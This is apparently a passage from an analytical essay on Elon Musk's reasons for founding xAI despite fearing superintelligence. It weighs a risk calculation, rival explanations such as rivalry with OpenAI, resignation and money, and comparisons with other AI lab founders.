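Unless xAI is very likely to win, whether its entry raises or lowers the total risk depends mainly on how much racing adds. Each point of risk from racing raises the total by 0.85 points, while each point of extra safety at xAI lowers it by only 0.15, so it takes almost six points of extra safety to offset one point from racing. Even if xAI's superintelligence were perfectly safe, its entry would still raise the total risk if racing added more than about 3.5 points.

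The calculation also shows why the argument appeals to confident people. In March 2023 Musk told Isaacson that because of Tesla's work on cars and robots, his engineers were ahead of OpenAI in creating full AGI. Someone who believed that might put the chance of coming first at 40%, which would make entry look like an excellent idea. But Musk has a long record of expecting his projects to succeed sooner than they do, and by the time of the Cursor talk he was admitting that xAI had fallen behind.

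None of these numbers is a measurement, and the example is unfair to Musk because it leaves out any good xAI does without winning. If xAI prevented a monopoly or embarrassed other companies into testing more, that would offset some of the harm from racing and could make the net effect beneficial. But the example also favors Musk by comparing founding xAI only with doing nothing, when he could have devoted the same money and attention to a treaty or to research.

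### Rival explanations

Whether an argument is good or bad doesn't determine whether it was the reason somebody acted. There are at least four other explanations of what Musk did, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Who has offered it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| He entered to make AI safer | Musk, in 2023 | xAI is more careful than its rivals |
| He gave up after his warnings failed | Musk, in 2026 | He stops seeking limits, and has no special need to win |
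| He trusts nobody else with control | Gizmodo; in part, Sutskever and Brockman | He opposes whoever is ahead and refuses to let others overrule him |
| He wants to beat OpenAI | Isaacson, in part; OpenAI | He treats OpenAI worse than equally powerful companies |
| He wants the money | OpenAI and Microsoft | His alarm rises and falls with his profits |

Resignation to the AI race is common in the industry. Bengio's letter quotes Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, on colleagues who accept that the race is happening and just try to make their own work as safe as possible. Musk's remark about joining the club expresses a similar attitude. But if Musk had only given up, not being used to losing would be no reason for him to spend $60 billion on a start-up. Resignation better explains why he stopped trying to prevent superintelligence than why he wants to build it first.

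Musk hasn't entirely stopped seeking limits on AI. In his July interview with The Economist, he proposed that leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, have a week or two to inspect each other's models before release, and that the government step in if a company failed to fix a problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that he wanted this "immediately". The same article notes that xAI has not joined the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats. Forum members do not show each other unreleased models, so Musk was asking for more than the forum does, but xAI could still have joined it in the meantime.

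Musk's distrust of other people's control over AI is consistent with his emails and his demands for votes, but less so with his business with Anthropic and Google. He also told The Economist that Chinese firms had a "good chance" of leading at some point, and he opposed efforts to ban American companies from using the Chinese models. If he feared anyone else owning superintelligence, the prospect of a Chinese lead would presumably alarm him. He seems instead to distrust particular people, above all Page, Hassabis and Altman.

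There is strong evidence of Musk's rivalry with OpenAI in the months when he founded xAI. Isaacson writes that Musk resented having founded and funded OpenAI only to be left out. In February 2023 he summoned Altman to Twitter's offices and challenged him to justify turning a charity into a business. Pastis reported that in May he told CNBC he had been "a huge idiot", referring to his departure from OpenAI before it took off. By July he was calling xAI "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023). He has since been far kinder to Anthropic, and he has sued only OpenAI.

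Rivalry with OpenAI cannot fully explain Musk's decision, because he wanted to build AGI at Tesla in early 2018, when OpenAI had little worth envying. He could also have felt both rivalry and real fear. Altman, who had good reason to call Musk a fraud, told the journalist Kara Swisher in 2023 that Musk was a jerk but "does really care" about what happens to humanity.

Musk told Isaacson in 2023 that he didn't need to be richer. Three years later he told Patel that an AI able to do anything a person can do at a computer would open up "trillions of dollars of revenue". These statements could both be true if he wants money mainly for other projects. He told The Economist that he keeps control of SpaceX to make sure it founds a colony on Mars, even at the expense of short-term profits.

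thezvi suggests that Musk deals with the risk from AI in ways that let him justify his actions and sleep at night. Bengio admits to something similar in his own past. He writes that for years he believed what he needed to believe in order to continue work he loved. Self-justification is not a fifth motive. It is a way for any of these motives to pass for the argument for entry, even in the mind of the person who has them.

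If that has happened, one would expect Musk's reasons to change while his conclusion stays the same. He first wanted to counter Google, then to keep up with it through Tesla, then to be more than a spectator, and by 2026 to join a race he could not stop. Each time he concluded that he should be building AI. But the situation also changed, so he may have honestly found new reasons for the same decision.

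### Other founders who warn and build

Musk is one of several AI company leaders who fear superintelligence and are trying to build it. Altman wrote in February 2023 that a misaligned superintelligence, or an autocratic regime with a decisive lead, could do "grievous harm to the world", Hagy reported. Hassabis gave Musk one of his first warnings about AI, and still says that after AGI arrives "we would be in uncharted territory" (a World Economic Forum podcast). Amodei has set out the danger in more detail than any of the others. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement on extinction and run companies that are ahead of xAI.

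The leaders of the four companies rely on much the same argument for entering the field. Bengio writes that each American company believes it must get there before the others and claims that only it will use AI morally, a claim he rejects in every case. Even for readers more sympathetic than Bengio, at most one of the four leaders can run the safest company, so at least three would be wrong to think they do. The argument also leads people to found competitors, as the sequence from Google to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI suggests.

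Unlike the other three, Musk expects humans to lose control of AI, and he relies mainly on giving it the right purpose. The others mostly present safety as a matter of keeping AI under human control through research teams, tests and published rules, though the companies' safety grades show that these methods are imperfect.

Musk also has fewer excuses for racing than other heads of AI labs. Bengio accepts that shareholders place real constraints on chief executives. Hassabis works for Google, and OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. SpaceX's other shareholders, however, can't outvote Musk. Amodei fears that authoritarian governments will get ahead, which gives him a reason to keep building even if he would rather not, but The Economist found Musk much less worried about Chinese laboratories.
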